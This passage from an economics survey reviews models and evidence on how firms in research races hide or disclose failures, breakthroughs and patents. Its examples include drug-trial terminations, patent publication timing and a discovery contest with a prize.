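Hidden failures make firms more careful only if the firms can see each other launch. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai 2022), launches are hidden too. A firm then can't tell whether its rival has quit or is already ahead, so it gathers less information before acting because it fears being too late. It may even launch a project that its rival has already found to be hopeless.

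### Evidence from drug trials

Drug development is a good place to test these ideas because firms register their trials and usually announce when they end a project. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) tracks 10,639 projects, each pairing one drug with one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, and only about a third of projects go on to the next phase.

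When a rival fails, the remaining firms have more of the market to themselves, but the failure may also mean that their own drugs won't work. To separate these effects, Krieger distinguished rivals that were treating the same disease from rivals whose drugs used the same biological mechanism. He compared how often firms ended projects in the six months after a rival's failure with how often they ended projects of the same age, in the same disease area, when no rival had recently failed.

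| What the failed drug shared with the firm's own | Change in the rate at which firms ended their projects |
|---|---|
| Both disease and mechanism | More than doubled |
| Mechanism only | Rose by about 18% |
| Disease only | No clear change |

Firms normally ended about 1.2 per cent of projects per quarter, so most projects continue even when that rate doubles. A rival's failure seems to matter more for what it reveals about the technology than for the competition it removes. Failures that removed a competitor without giving information about the technology made firms less likely to end their own projects only in markets that had few competitors to begin with. Firms with projects in the final phase of trials reacted less to every kind of news, presumably because they had more evidence of their own.

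Krieger found no rise in terminations in the three quarters before a rival's announcement, which suggests that firms were reacting to the news rather than independently finding the same flaw in similar drugs. Several further checks designed to exclude independent failures gave similar results. Some firms also said they were reacting to a rival. After Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a drug with the same mechanism and cited Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers stopped three such trials.

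Krieger roughly estimates that without this learning, firms would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, at a cost of more than two billion dollars. This supports the case for publishing failures. But Krieger assumes that firms don't delay their own trials in the hope of learning from someone else's, arguing that waiting is too expensive because it uses up patent life.

More recent evidence casts doubt on that assumption. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, examines a US Food and Drug Administration rule that took effect in 2017 and required companies to report trial results whether or not the drug won approval. The share of unsuccessful phase II trials with results reported within two years rose from 60 to 75 per cent. The median phase II trial also lengthened from about 700 days to about 900, and the share of phase I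 trials followed by another trial within a year fell from nearly 70 per cent to below 50.

Comparisons before and after a rule can reflect other changes, such as rising costs. More persuasive evidence is that, after 2017, firms ran their own trials at fewer sites and took longer to complete them when many related trials had finished but their results had not been reported, as one would expect if firms were waiting for those results. Cunningham and colleagues found similar patterns when they excluded data from after March 2020, so the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to explain the slowdown.

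Publishing failures thus seems to have delayed research here, whereas in the model of Bobtcheff and colleagues it makes firms act sooner. The difference probably comes from the cost of trials. When a firm learns for free, a rival's results only help it decide faster, but when a trial costs millions, those results can replace part of the firm's own work, and the firm may do better to let the rival go first. Cunningham and colleagues show in a simple model that full disclosure can then be worse for society than partial disclosure, if patients benefit enough from getting a successful drug early.

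## Announcing progress to make rivals give up

Firms may hide their failures but want rivals to hear about their successes. A follower that learns it is behind usually slows down, so a leader could gain by proving its lead. But the proof could backfire if the rival has already caught up, because it would then work harder, or if the proof contains something the rival can use.

### What a leader gains and loses

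Kocourek extends his private two-stage race by letting a firm that has made its first breakthrough prove this to its rival at any time, at no cost and without revealing any technical knowledge. One of his examples is a SpaceX launch, which shows what a rocket can do without revealing how to build it.

The leader has to decide without knowing how much progress its rival has made. The table shows how hard the rival works in each case, using the discount rate of 0.1 from the earlier examples. The figures come from solving Kocourek's equations numerically.

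| Rival's actual position | Rival's effort if the leader stays silent | Rival's effort if the leader discloses |
|---|---|---|
| In the first stage, early in the race | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| In the first stage, in the long run | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Past the first stage, early in the race | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Past the first stage, in the long run | 0.58 | 0.67 |

If the rival is still in the first stage and hears the news early, it cuts its effort by about a sixth. If it has already passed that stage, it learns that the race is tied and raises its effort by about a third. Even a rival that slows down at first will speed up if it later catches up. Disclosure therefore works best against a rival that is behind and likely to stay behind for long.

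The leader also loses a chance to learn how much progress its rival has made. The rival might have disclosed a breakthrough of its own if the leader had stayed silent, but it never will once the leader has disclosed.

This is because a firm that catches up with a known leader has an advantage while the leader is unaware of it. In the example, the firm's position is worth between 0.33 and 0.35 of the prize as long as it keeps quiet. If it proved it had caught up, the leader would raise its effort to 0.70, reducing the value of the firm's position to 0.30. Kocourek proves that no firm is ever the second to disclose, however difficult the research.

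As in Chen and Liu's contest, the follower also keeps working because it might catch up unnoticed. A leader's announcement discourages it less than fully public progress would. The follower works at 0.28 or 0.29 after a voluntary disclosure, compared with 0.25 in the public race.

### How difficult research has to be

Whether the gain outweighs the losses depends on research difficulty, α*r*/*v*. Kocourek finds three ranges of difficulty, and he also expresses their boundaries in terms of the payoff a firm with no rival could expect at the start of the project.

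| Research difficulty | Expected payoff of a firm with no rival | What a firm does after its first breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.1113 | More than 34.8% of the prize | Never discloses |
| Between about 0.1113 and 0.1707 | 26.3% to 34.8% of the prize | Discloses with some probability, which falls to zero over time |
| Above about 0.1707 | Less than 26.3% of the prize | Discloses at once, unless its rival already has |

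With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a firm with no rival would need about seven years on average to finish a project at the lower boundary and nearly ten at the upper one. In shorter projects a rival is likely to catch up soon, so by disclosing its progress, the leader would only warn it that the finish will be close. The running example has a difficulty of 0.1, so neither firm in it ever discloses.

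In the middle range, each firm wants its rival to know that it is ahead but would rather the rival disclosed first. If the rival never disclosed, a firm would disclose because it would learn nothing by waiting. If the rival always disclosed at once, the firm would wait because it would hear as soon as the rival caught up. It is therefore not stable for both firms to disclose at once or for both never to disclose. In equilibrium, each firm discloses just often enough to leave the other indifferent between disclosing and waiting. After a certain date, both stop disclosing because the rival is too likely to have caught up.

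The boundaries are sharp, but disclosing gains the leader little. In the range of difficulties that Kocourek plots, the gain never exceeds about half a per cent of the prize. In the running example, the leader's position is worth about 0.52 whether it discloses or not. Kocourek deliberately leaves out other reasons to disclose or stay silent, such as attracting investors or avoiding technology leaks, and these could easily matter more.

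Disclosure also depends on differences between the firms. Two firms that both face a difficulty of 0.1 never disclose, and two that both face 0.2 disclose immediately. If one firm faces 0.1 and the other 0.2, for instance because the second has higher research costs, only the first ever discloses, and it does so immediately if it succeeds before a certain date. Its rival is likely to remain behind for a long time. If the weaker firm disclosed, it would be warning a competitor that will probably catch up.

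Firms may also disclose less than would benefit them both. In Kocourek's model, both firms have higher expected payoffs at the start of the race if the first to succeed must disclose at once than if neither can disclose, provided difficulty is above about 0.0334. But a firm that has made the breakthrough prefers to hide it unless difficulty exceeds 0.1113. Kocourek suggests encouraging disclosure in moderately difficult research, although the benefit is again only a fraction of a per cent and he counts only the firms' payoffs. Forcing both firms to reveal all their progress is always worse for them than letting them choose.

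### When the proof helps the rival

In practice, most proofs of progress reveal something about the research itself. In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, Gill (2004) studies a leader that already has its intermediate results and a follower still waiting for its own. Results range from 0 to 1, and better ones lead on average to a more valuable product. Each firm then either pays a development cost to finish its product or abandons the project. If both finish, competition reduces what each product earns.

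Disclosure costs the leader a small amount, so a leader about to abandon the project would not disclose. The follower therefore takes disclosure as a sign that the leader will continue, and it needs better results of its own to continue as well. But the follower also learns from what it sees. If its results are worse than the leader's, disclosure closes a fraction *s* of the gap, where *s* measures the spillover.

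Suppose the follower needs a result of at least *m* to continue if the leader stays silent, and a higher result *T* if it is sure that the leader will continue. A follower with a result of *y* can raise it to *y* + *s*(*x* − *y*) when a leader with a better result *x* discloses. It then continues if this improved result reaches *T*. Disclosure therefore puts off more followers than it helps only if

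*x* < [*T* − *m*(1 − *s*)]/*s*

The leader discloses when this condition holds, provided its own results are good enough to be worth developing. The larger the spillover, the fewer results satisfy the condition.

Suppose development costs 0.5, half the value of the best possible product, and each product earns 80 per cent of its normal value if both firms finish. In Gill's equations, the leader then abandons the project if its result is below about 0.18. With a spillover of 0.1, it discloses every result that it goes on to develop. With a spillover of 0.5, it discloses only results between 0.18 and 0.31, to convince the follower that it is continuing. It keeps better results secret because disclosing them would help the follower too much.

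This pattern depends on the development cost and on how much the firms hurt each other by competing:

- If development is cheap and competition is mild, both firms continue whatever happens, so the leader has no reason to disclose.
- If development is very expensive, any disclosure makes the follower quit, however much it learns. The leader can then safely disclose every result worth developing.
- If competition is severe and costs are moderate, the follower assumes that the leader is continuing even without proof. The leader puts off some or all followers without disclosing anything.

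A leader may also disclose to secure a reward for the stage it has completed. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, assume that the first stage carries a reward *p*₁ and the final product carries a reward *p*₂. Disclosure gives the rival the whole first-stage solution, and both firms then work on the second stage. If the rival has already solved the first stage in secret, the two firms split *p*₁ equally.

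Neither firm knows at the start whether the first stage can be solved. If it can, each firm solves it at a rate *H*. Either firm then completes the second stage at a rate μ. A successful firm that delays disclosure for a moment risks losing half of *p*₁, because its rival may solve the first stage too. In return, it may complete the second stage alone and win the half of *p*₂ that it would otherwise expect to lose. Early in the race, it therefore discloses if

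*p*₁*H* > *p*₂μ

This changes as the race goes on. Staying in the first stage costs money, so a firm that has neither succeeded nor heard of a success eventually gives up. If its rival disclosed a success shortly before that date, it would learn that the problem is solvable, receive the solution and stay in the race. A firm that succeeds late therefore keeps quiet and waits for the other to leave. The period in which firms hide a success lasts

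ln[*H*(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₁*H* − *p*₂μ)]/(*H* + μ)

In Song and Zhao's example, *H* is 1, μ is 0.5, *p*₁ is 1 and *p*₂ is 0.2, and the firms are initially 80 per cent confident that the first stage is solvable. Staying in costs 0.8 per unit of time. If time is measured in years, firms disclose any success in the first 0.103 years, hide any success from then until 0.294 years, and quit at 0.294 years if they have had none. If staying in costs only 0.2, the secretive period is just as long but starts after 1.346 years.

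In Kocourek's race the leader discourages the follower by announcing its progress, but here the leader does so by staying silent. The results differ because Kocourek's firms know the project is feasible. When firms don't know this, proof of one firm's success also encourages its rival by showing that the project can work, so a leader trying to drive out its rival avoids revealing it.

Secrecy can make both firms give up too early, because each worries that the other has already solved the problem and would take half the reward. In the example with a cost of 0.8, they spend a combined 0.588 years on the first stage before quitting, while a single firm would spend 0.693 years. At the lower cost of 0.2, two firms together persist slightly longer than one would.

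An announcement can encourage a rival even if it contains no technical details. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that announces a pending patent application. If the follower's research has little in common with the leader's, the risk of infringing the patent can deter it from investing. If the two projects are very similar, the leader's success suggests that the follower's project will work too, and the follower invests. Consistent with this, in US industries where firms tend to cut back when a rival becomes stronger, firms issued more press releases about patent applications when competitors' products, and so probably their research, were less alike. The prediction is different for industries where firms respond to a stronger rival by competing harder.

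### Empty claims and meaningful silence

A firm can easily claim, without proof, to have passed the first stage. A firm still in that stage could make the same claim to frighten its rival, just as Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force in the late 1950s. A rival that understands this has no reason to believe either firm.

Companies nevertheless announce products long before they are ready. Gill cites a study by Bayus and colleagues of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Firms announced 60 per cent of them at least six months before launch and 22 per cent at least a year before. Competitors complained that Microsoft sometimes announced software it had not yet developed.

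Rivals are more likely to believe a claim they can't verify if a false one would harm whoever made it. Competition authorities, for example, may penalise a company that announces a launch date to deter rivals and then misses it. Technical details can also make a claim more believable, though rivals can use them. When Boeing named its planned 7E7 airliner in January 2003, it said that the name signalled its commitment to the project. That June it announced that composite materials would make up most of the wing and fuselage, which gave competitors more specific information to judge and learn from.

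It is much harder for a firm to prove that it has made no progress than to prove that it has. A follower would sometimes like to prove this, because a leader works less hard when it knows its rival is behind. But a firm that had secretly caught up would also want to appear behind, and it could show inspectors one laboratory while keeping its successful prototype in another. Kocourek therefore assumes that firms can prove a breakthrough but not the lack of one.

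Rivals can still learn from silence if they expect successful firms to disclose. When difficulty is above 0.1707 in Kocourek's race, each firm would disclose a first breakthrough at once. While both are silent, each knows that the other is still in the first stage, so neither changes its effort. When difficulty is below 0.1113, successful firms don't disclose, and each firm's belief that its rival has made a breakthrough rises as it does in the private race. Between these levels, that belief rises more slowly, because a successful rival might have disclosed.

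In Gill's model, a leader may be silent because it has given up or because its results are too good to share. In the example with a spillover of 0.1, a silent leader has given up. With a spillover of 0.5, either explanation is possible, and the follower should put the chance that the leader is continuing at about 80 per cent. The follower is then almost as cautious as if it had seen proof. Secrecy therefore hurts the leader less when everyone knows that firms hide their best results.

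*Deterrent Disclosure* (Glaeser and Landsman, 2019) describes early theories in which managers reveal what they know because investors would otherwise assume the worst. A company might therefore publish a breakthrough to reassure its shareholders even if it would rather hide it from competitors. This makes it hard to tell from a disclosure alone whether the company was addressing investors or rivals.

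### Evidence from early patent publication

To test whether firms use disclosure to deter competitors, Glaeser and Landsman look at when firms disclose their patent applications. An application describes the invention in detail, and patent examiners check it, so it is far more credible than a press release. The US patent office publishes applications 18 months after filing if the applicant also seeks protection abroad. Otherwise it publishes them when it decides the case, on average 34 months after filing. Applicants can ask for earlier publication.

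In a sample of 206,636 successful applications by publicly traded companies, firms in more competitive industries published sooner. Starting from the average, an increase of one standard deviation in industry concentration (the degree to which a few companies dominate) was associated with a delay of slightly more than three months.

This comparison alone can't show that competition causes early publication, since publication might drive competitors away. Glaeser and Landsman therefore also use changes in import tariffs, which alter the amount of foreign competition in an industry. They compare how publication timing changed in affected and unaffected industries. Firms took longer to publish when tariffs rose and weakened competition, and published sooner when tariffs fell.

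Firms in affected industries did not change their behaviour before the tariffs changed. Tariff cuts also had about as large an effect as tariff increases. Lobbying for protection could explain the effect of increases but probably not that of cuts, because firms rarely lobby for more foreign competition. These findings are fairly strong evidence that competition leads firms to publish earlier.

The study distinguishes firms that compete for customers from firms that work on similar technology. Apple and Intel, for example, do related research but do not compete to sell semiconductors. Firms published later when they faced more technological competition, as one would expect if they worried about spillovers, and earlier when they faced more competition for customers.

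The evidence on why firms publish early is weaker. They might want to deter competitors, or to advertise an invention to competitors that could pay to license it. Glaeser and Landsman reason that licensing would make competitors' products more similar to the firm's own, while deterrence would make them less similar. They find that earlier publication is associated with declining similarity, which favours deterrence. But firms may publish early when an invention is unusually distinctive, and their products might then have diverged from competitors' anyway.

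The similarity test also can't rule out that firms published early to impress investors. The link between competition and early publication was stronger for companies that outsiders knew less about. Glaeser and Landsman take this to mean that firms rely on patents when they have no other credible way to warn competitors, but the firms could also have been trying to reassure shareholders.

If early publication does drive competitors away, the reason could be fear of a patent lawsuit rather than discouragement at having fallen behind. The effect may also differ between industries. Glaeser and Landsman mention a 2014 study by James, in which public research announcements were associated with less patenting by competitors when drug companies made them, but more when makers of communications equipment did.

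The study also covers only inventions complete enough to patent, and it measures changes in competitors' products, not in their research effort. It supports the general idea that firms under competitive pressure use credible disclosure against their rivals, but it does not test Kocourek's narrower prediction that a leader will reveal an intermediate breakthrough only when research is difficult.

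## Keeping a breakthrough secret, patenting it or publishing it

A firm that patents a breakthrough shows that it is ahead and has to describe the technology, but in return it gets the right to stop others from using it. If it publishes the technology instead, it gives away the knowledge without getting that right. Secrecy protects it only until a rival finds the same thing. Surveys cited by Angenendt and Ganglmair suggest that firms rely on secrecy more widely than on patents.

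The usual explanations for this are that competitors may read a patent and find a way around it, and that a patent expires, while a secret can last indefinitely if it doesn't leak. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) leave out both problems and find that a firm may still prefer secrecy, because a rival unaware of the breakthrough will make worse decisions.

### Two ways to build the same product

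In Kim and Poggi's model, two firms race to develop a product, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Each can use a method it already has, or first search for a new one that would make development faster. Their example is the race to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Oxford–AstraZeneca and Janssen used viral vectors, which researchers had already used in earlier outbreaks. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used messenger RNA, which still needed basic research but promised faster development once that was done.

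Each firm divides fixed resources between researching the new method and building with the old one. A firm that only does research discovers the new method at rate *m*. A firm completes the product at rate *L* if it only builds with the old method, and at rate *H* if it builds with the new one. Each firm pays the same running cost whatever it does, and doesn't discount the future. Both firms know that the new method can be found, and that finding and using it takes less time on average than using the old one.

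A firm with no rival would therefore always do the research. With a rival it may not, because a firm that is still researching has no immediate chance of winning. Suppose the rival will finish at a constant rate *h*. A firm that builds with the old method wins with probability *L*/(*L* + *h*). A firm that does research has to make the discovery and then complete the product, both before the rival finishes, so it wins with probability

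*m*/(*m* + *h*) × *H*/(*H* + *h*)

This is the larger of the two probabilities if *h* is less than

*mH*(1/*L* − 1/*m* − 1/*H*)

The bracket is the average time the new method saves. Research is worthwhile only if the rival's rate of finishing is below the value of the whole expression. Including running costs doesn't change this threshold.

Suppose *L* is 0.2 and *H* is 1 per year. A firm then takes an average of five years to develop the product with the old method, or one year once it has the new method. The threshold is 4*m* − 1.

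| Discovery rate *m* | Threshold | What a firm does when progress is public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Researches the new method, whatever its rival has achieved |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Researches at first, but builds with the old method once its rival has the new one |
| 0.27 | 0.08 | Builds with the old method from the start |

A rival that has the new method finishes at a rate of 1. If *m* is 1, the rival's rate is below the threshold, so a follower continues its research, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of winning, against 17 per cent with the old method. If *m* is 0.4, research would give it only a 14 per cent chance, so it switches to the old method. Kim and Poggi call this a fall-back strategy. If *m* is 0.27, the threshold is below even the rate at which a rival finishes with the old method, so neither firm ever does research.

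The follower in Kocourek's race slows down after a rival's breakthrough. Here the follower's total spending stays the same, but it may give up on the better technology and hope to finish quickly with the worse one.

### How secrecy keeps a rival researching

When progress is private, a firm doesn't know when its rival has found the new method, so it can't switch at the right moment. If *m* is 0.4 and both firms are researching, the firm puts the chance that its rival has the new method at about 23 per cent after one year without a winner and 36 per cent after three, and never above 40 per cent. It therefore expects its rival to finish at a rate of at most 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.6. It continues its research however long the race lasts, even if its rival found the new method years ago.

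If the discovery rate is slightly lower, the firms eventually split their resources between research and the old method. At an *m* of 0.32, both only do research for about a year and a half. They then move a third of their resources to the old method, and after that each firm's belief about the other stays at about 23 per cent. Other outcomes may be possible in this case, and Kim and Poggi choose the symmetric equilibrium with the shortest race.

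Secrecy delays the product by keeping firms from sharing the new method and from switching when they should. In the example with an *m* of 0.4, the lack of sharing causes far more of the delay. If the firm that makes the discovery shares it at once, the product takes 1.75 years on average. If firms can see each other's progress but can't share the method, it takes 2.08 years. If they can't see each other's progress either, it takes 2.11 years, about nine days longer.

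### Why a patent strengthens the rival's position

A patent lets a firm license its method to a rival for a fee. In Kim and Poggi's model, the patent holder offers the rival a licence at a take-it-or-leave-it price. The rival will pay at most the difference between its expected payoff with the licence and its expected payoff if it builds with the old method. Both firms gain from finishing sooner, so they always reach a deal. When progress is public, the first firm to discover the new method always patents it.

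When progress is private, the rival also learns from the leader's patent that it is behind. The rival then gives up its own search, and if it refuses the licence, it can build with the old method, with a one-in-six chance of winning. If the leader had kept quiet, the rival would have continued its research with only a one-in-seven chance. Patenting therefore gives the rival a better alternative to buying a licence, so it will pay less for one.

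This explains why a large prize can lead to secrecy. Once the leader has the new method, the race lasts an average of 0.5 years with a licence and 0.86 years without one, so a licence saves each firm about 0.36 years of running costs, whatever the prize. But a licence also raises the rival's chance of winning from one in seven to one in six. That loses the leader about a forty-second of the prize on average, so the loss grows with the prize. The two effects balance when the prize is worth 29 years of one firm's running costs.

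This calculation leaves out the risk that a rival might later make the same discovery and patent it while the firm is keeping it secret. Prior-use rights partly protect the firm by letting it continue to use a technology that it developed independently before someone else patented it. US law includes a defence of this kind. Kim and Poggi measure the strength of these rights by β, the probability that a firm with its own earlier discovery can successfully challenge a rival's patent.

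The next table applies their formulas to the example with *m* = 0.4. All amounts are in years of one firm's running costs, and the last three columns show what the leader can expect to earn.

| Prize | Licence fee | Patent and license | Secrecy, prior-use rights certain | Secrecy, no prior-use rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 9 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| 29 | 10 | 24 | 24 | 21.1 |
| 59 | 20 | 49 | 49.7 | 44 |

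Without prior-use rights, patenting is better than secrecy for a prize of any size. In this example, firms patent and license for any prize when β is 0.75 or less. When β is 0.95, they patent every discovery if the prize is below about 37 and hide every discovery if it is above about 55. Between these values, Kim and Poggi expect firms to patent some discoveries and hide others. When β is 0.9, firms hide every discovery only if the prize is above about 449. Firms therefore hide every discovery only when the prize is large and the prior-use defence almost never fails.

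Secrecy also helps the leader only if the rival would act differently on learning that it was behind. If *m* is 1, the rival would do research either way, so the leader always patents.

In the model, a larger prize can slow innovation. If the prize is too small, no firm does research. If it is moderate, firms do research and share what they find, but if it is very large they may stop sharing, and in the example the product then takes a fifth longer to develop. Kim and Poggi note that large final rewards also lead firms to withhold intermediate discoveries in a 2023 model by Chatterjee and colleagues, where rivals can copy whatever a firm discloses.

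The advantage of secrecy is small, however. With a prize of 59 and certain prior-use rights, secrecy raises the leader's payoff by about 1.5 per cent, so a modest legal cost or the fear of a leak could reverse the decision. The result also depends partly on the assumption that firms don't discount the future. If they did, finishing sooner would be worth more when the prize was larger, and sharing would be more attractive.

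A firm might also avoid patenting because a patent attracts competition. The 2026 article *Protecting Intermediate Innovations When Ideas Are Scarce* considers the case where patenting an intermediate innovation starts a race for the final product, in which firms may duplicate one another's work.

### Claiming a discovery or improving it first

Kim and Poggi assume that a firm must patent a discovery immediately or not at all. In practice, it can improve the discovery in secret and then patent a more valuable version, at the risk that a rival will patent first.

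Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, work out how long firms wait. Each firm makes a breakthrough at a rate λ, which its rivals can't observe. The value of its invention, *U*, then grows, quickly at first and more slowly later, until one firm files a patent and ends the race. In equilibrium, a firm with *N* rivals files at the time *T* after its breakthrough when

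*U*′(*T*) = *c* + *rU*(*T*) + *N*λ[*U*(*T*) − *u*]

The left side is the rate at which the invention is still gaining value. The right side adds up the costs of waiting, which are the running cost *c*, the interest lost by collecting later, and the risk that a rival files first and leaves the firm with a loser's payoff of *u*. Since every firm waits the same length of time after its breakthrough, rivals file at the same rate as they make breakthroughs, *N*λ.

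For example, suppose an invention is worth 1 − e^(−*t*) after *t* years of improvement, so its value rises from 0 towards 1. If the discount rate is 0.1, the running cost is 0.05, λ is 0.5 and losers get nothing, the equation gives these results:

| Number of rivals | Years of improvement before filing | Value of the invention when filed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 0.86 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.59 |
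| Three | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Hopenhayn and Squintani call this effect fear of pre-emption. They cite Alexander Graham Bell, who knew that others were working on a telephone and rushed his application to the patent office before he had finished the invention. Elisha Gray filed a notice of a competing invention on the same day.

Hopenhayn and Squintani show that firms can disclose inventions too early for society's good, before developing them properly, although economists have usually worried about firms disclosing too late. Each firm also ignores the running costs its rivals pay while the race continues, which pushes it in the other direction, towards waiting too long. Firms are therefore more likely to file for a patent too early where research is cheap and breakthroughs are frequent, and too late where research is expensive and breakthroughs are rare.

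To see how much this might matter, Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted an extended version of the model to the US seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s. They estimated that society would have gained most if firms had spent 43 per cent longer on research, and that the inventions firms patented had only 62 per cent of the social value of the best possible ones. Weaker patents would have raised welfare by 5 per cent if the number of firms had stayed the same, but by 46 per cent if they had also reduced the number of firms from four to two, because each firm would have had less reason to hurry.

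These estimates are only illustrative, because nobody could observe how quickly a hidden seed variety gained value. Hopenhayn and Squintani instead chose growth rates that reproduced the industry's research times and returns. There is more direct evidence for fear of pre-emption. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite a 2005 study by Cohen and Ichii, which used US patent office records and found that competition in patent races led firms to disclose sooner. A survey of 1,478 US manufacturing laboratories also found that firms delayed disclosure when they were not racing for a patent.

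Stronger patents don't necessarily lead firms to disclose inventions sooner. They make the current version of an invention more valuable, but they also increase the reward for improving it. If the reward for improving it increases more, firms wait longer to patent. Higher patent fees could also cause delay. Llambias and Murphy (2026) find in *Research Races* that high fees encourage firms to continue developing an invention instead of patenting it in pieces.

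Fear of pre-emption also depends on what rivals can see. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, compare public and private progress in a race where two firms' inventions improve in random steps. When progress is private, each firm files for a patent once its invention is good enough, and it lowers this standard over time as it becomes more worried that its rival is about to file. When progress is public, each firm can see when its rival is close to filing and will file a slightly worse invention to get in first. The rival foresees this and lowers its own standard, and so on. Firms therefore file sooner when progress is public.

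Secrecy can help firms by giving them time to improve their inventions. If each firm's payoff depends only on its own invention, two competitors file sooner than would maximise their joint profit, and secrecy narrows that gap. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* also finds that private information tends to protect profits, in a model where a firm doesn't know whether it has a competitor until the competitor acts.

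Scientists face a similar choice between publishing a new idea and developing it further. In *Researchers' Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti model researchers who make breakthroughs privately and decide how long to let their ideas mature before claiming priority. The race lowers the quality of research, but less for researchers closer to the technological frontier, who gain more from waiting. When two researchers differ in ability, the more efficient one always waits longer. A researcher may therefore publish quickly because of a weaker position rather than greater ability.

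Even firms that share a technology may want to hide their improvements from each other. In the model in *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2021), each firm divides its resources between using a shared technology and improving it. A small improvement makes the technology more profitable to use, so the other firms do less research after hearing of it. In one equilibrium, firms refine their improvements in secret until one of them has something large enough to disclose, and then all research stops. Until then, the firms duplicate one another's work and lose the benefit of small improvements. They can still be better off than if they had to disclose every improvement immediately, provided there are enough firms and the size of improvements is uncertain enough.

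### Publishing to block a rival's patent

An inventor can patent only something new, so patent examiners compare each application with prior art, which is everything already publicly known. A firm that publishes related results can therefore make it harder for a rival to get a patent. Song and Zhao list this among the reasons for disclosing research before a race is over.

Hopenhayn and Squintani describe a 2005 model by Baker and Mezzetti in which market leaders publish technology that their own patents don't cover, so that competitors' inventions no longer look new enough to patent. They add that this may harm society if it discourages research. A follower could also publish what it knows when a rival is about to qualify for a patent. The rival may then have to make a larger advance before filing, which would give the follower time to catch up.

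Publishing to prevent a rival's patent can fail because the publication also helps the rival. *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Ponce, 2007) separates the legal effect of disclosure, which makes a patent less likely, from the knowledge effect, which makes the rival's research cheaper.

For example, suppose a competing invention is worth something to the rival only if the rival can patent it. With the quadratic costs used earlier, the rival's effort is proportional to its chance of getting a patent divided by its cost parameter. Suppose a publication lowers that chance from 80 to 50 per cent and also lowers the cost parameter. The rival then does less research if the cost parameter falls by less than 37.5 per cent, and more if it falls further.

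The publishing firm may still benefit in that case, because it cares about how often the rival gets a patent, not how hard the rival works. The rival would make more inventions but could patent a smaller share of them. In the example, the rival obtains patents less often unless the publication lowers the rival's cost parameter by more than about 61 per cent. A firm that wants to block a patent therefore does best to publish results that count heavily as prior art but give the rival little practical help. Such results may be hard to find when the main obstacle is knowing how to do something.

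### What happened when patent applications became public

The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 introduced the 18-month publication rule in the United States. Because lawmakers imposed this change on firms, researchers can use it to study the effects of disclosure without explaining why some firms chose to disclose earlier.

The rule lets each firm see its competitors' inventions sooner, but it also lets competitors see the firm's own inventions sooner. Angenendt and Ganglmair cite a 2021 study by Kim and Valentine, which found that the effect on a firm's incentive to innovate depends on which of these matters more. An average across firms could therefore hide gains for firms that mostly learn from rivals and losses for firms whose rivals mostly learn from them.

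Earlier publication may also prevent firms from repeating each other's research. Hegde and colleagues (2023) and Lück and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of changes in disclosure, and the latter tested this idea directly in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*. In theory, the benefit should be greatest when two firms are on the same path and neither knows it, as when the rival in Kim and Poggi's race is still searching for a method the leader already has. Publication after 18 months would come too late for many such races. The race in the example above, for example, lasts about two years on average.

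Publication can prevent duplication only if firms read what others publish. Hopenhayn and Squintani mention a 1998 white paper claiming that 30 per cent of research spending in Europe and the United States duplicated already patented research. The figure is hard to assess, but if it is roughly right, much of the waste comes from firms overlooking patents they could already read, and publishing applications sooner would not reduce that waste.

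Some firms clearly do look at patents. Glaeser and Landsman cite a survey of visitors to US patent libraries in 1991 and 1992, 17 per cent of whom were doing legal, product or market research. Companies such as AT&T, IBM and Lucent have systematically mapped patents. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (2024) quotes an advertisement for a patent-monitoring service that suggests a company may want to develop similar, non-infringing technology if its competitors are patenting heavily in one field. A patent application can thus attract rivals to a field as well as deter them.

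Evidence on stronger patent rights is also mixed. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite a study by Josh Lerner of 177 changes in patent policy across 60 countries between 1850 and 2000. It found some support for an inverted U, in which strengthening weak patents brings more applications but strengthening strong ones brings fewer. Several studies of individual countries and industries found no clear relationship. An inverted U would fit the idea that very strong patents encourage firms to wait, but application counts do not show how long firms kept inventions secret before filing.

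The 18-month rule also lets firms announce an application before the patent office publishes it. Angenendt and Ganglmair studied press releases that did this. In 2015, for example, ProPhotonix announced an application for a heat sink used in optical modules, and PyroGenesis announced one for a process that makes high-purity silicon. The two companies dated from 1951 and 1991, so neither was a start-up seeking its first investors.

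Competitors who read such an announcement can't yet tell how much the patent will cover. Angenendt and Ganglmair found a link between these announcements and product similarity, which supports the idea that firms time their disclosures with competitors in mind. But product similarity is an imperfect measure of whether two firms' research will succeed or fail together. Two firms may sell similar products made in very different ways, or use the same technology in unrelated products. The study also measures how often firms make announcements, not whether their rivals then do less research.

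## Showing or hiding milestones in contests for a discovery

An organisation that offers a prize for a discovery can decide what competitors learn about each other. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10 per cent more accurate. Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare write in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests* that Netflix thought this would be hard but probably achievable. The Heritage Prize offered $3 million for predicting hospital readmissions from patient data with a set level of accuracy. About 13,000 people took part, and after two years none had reached that level.

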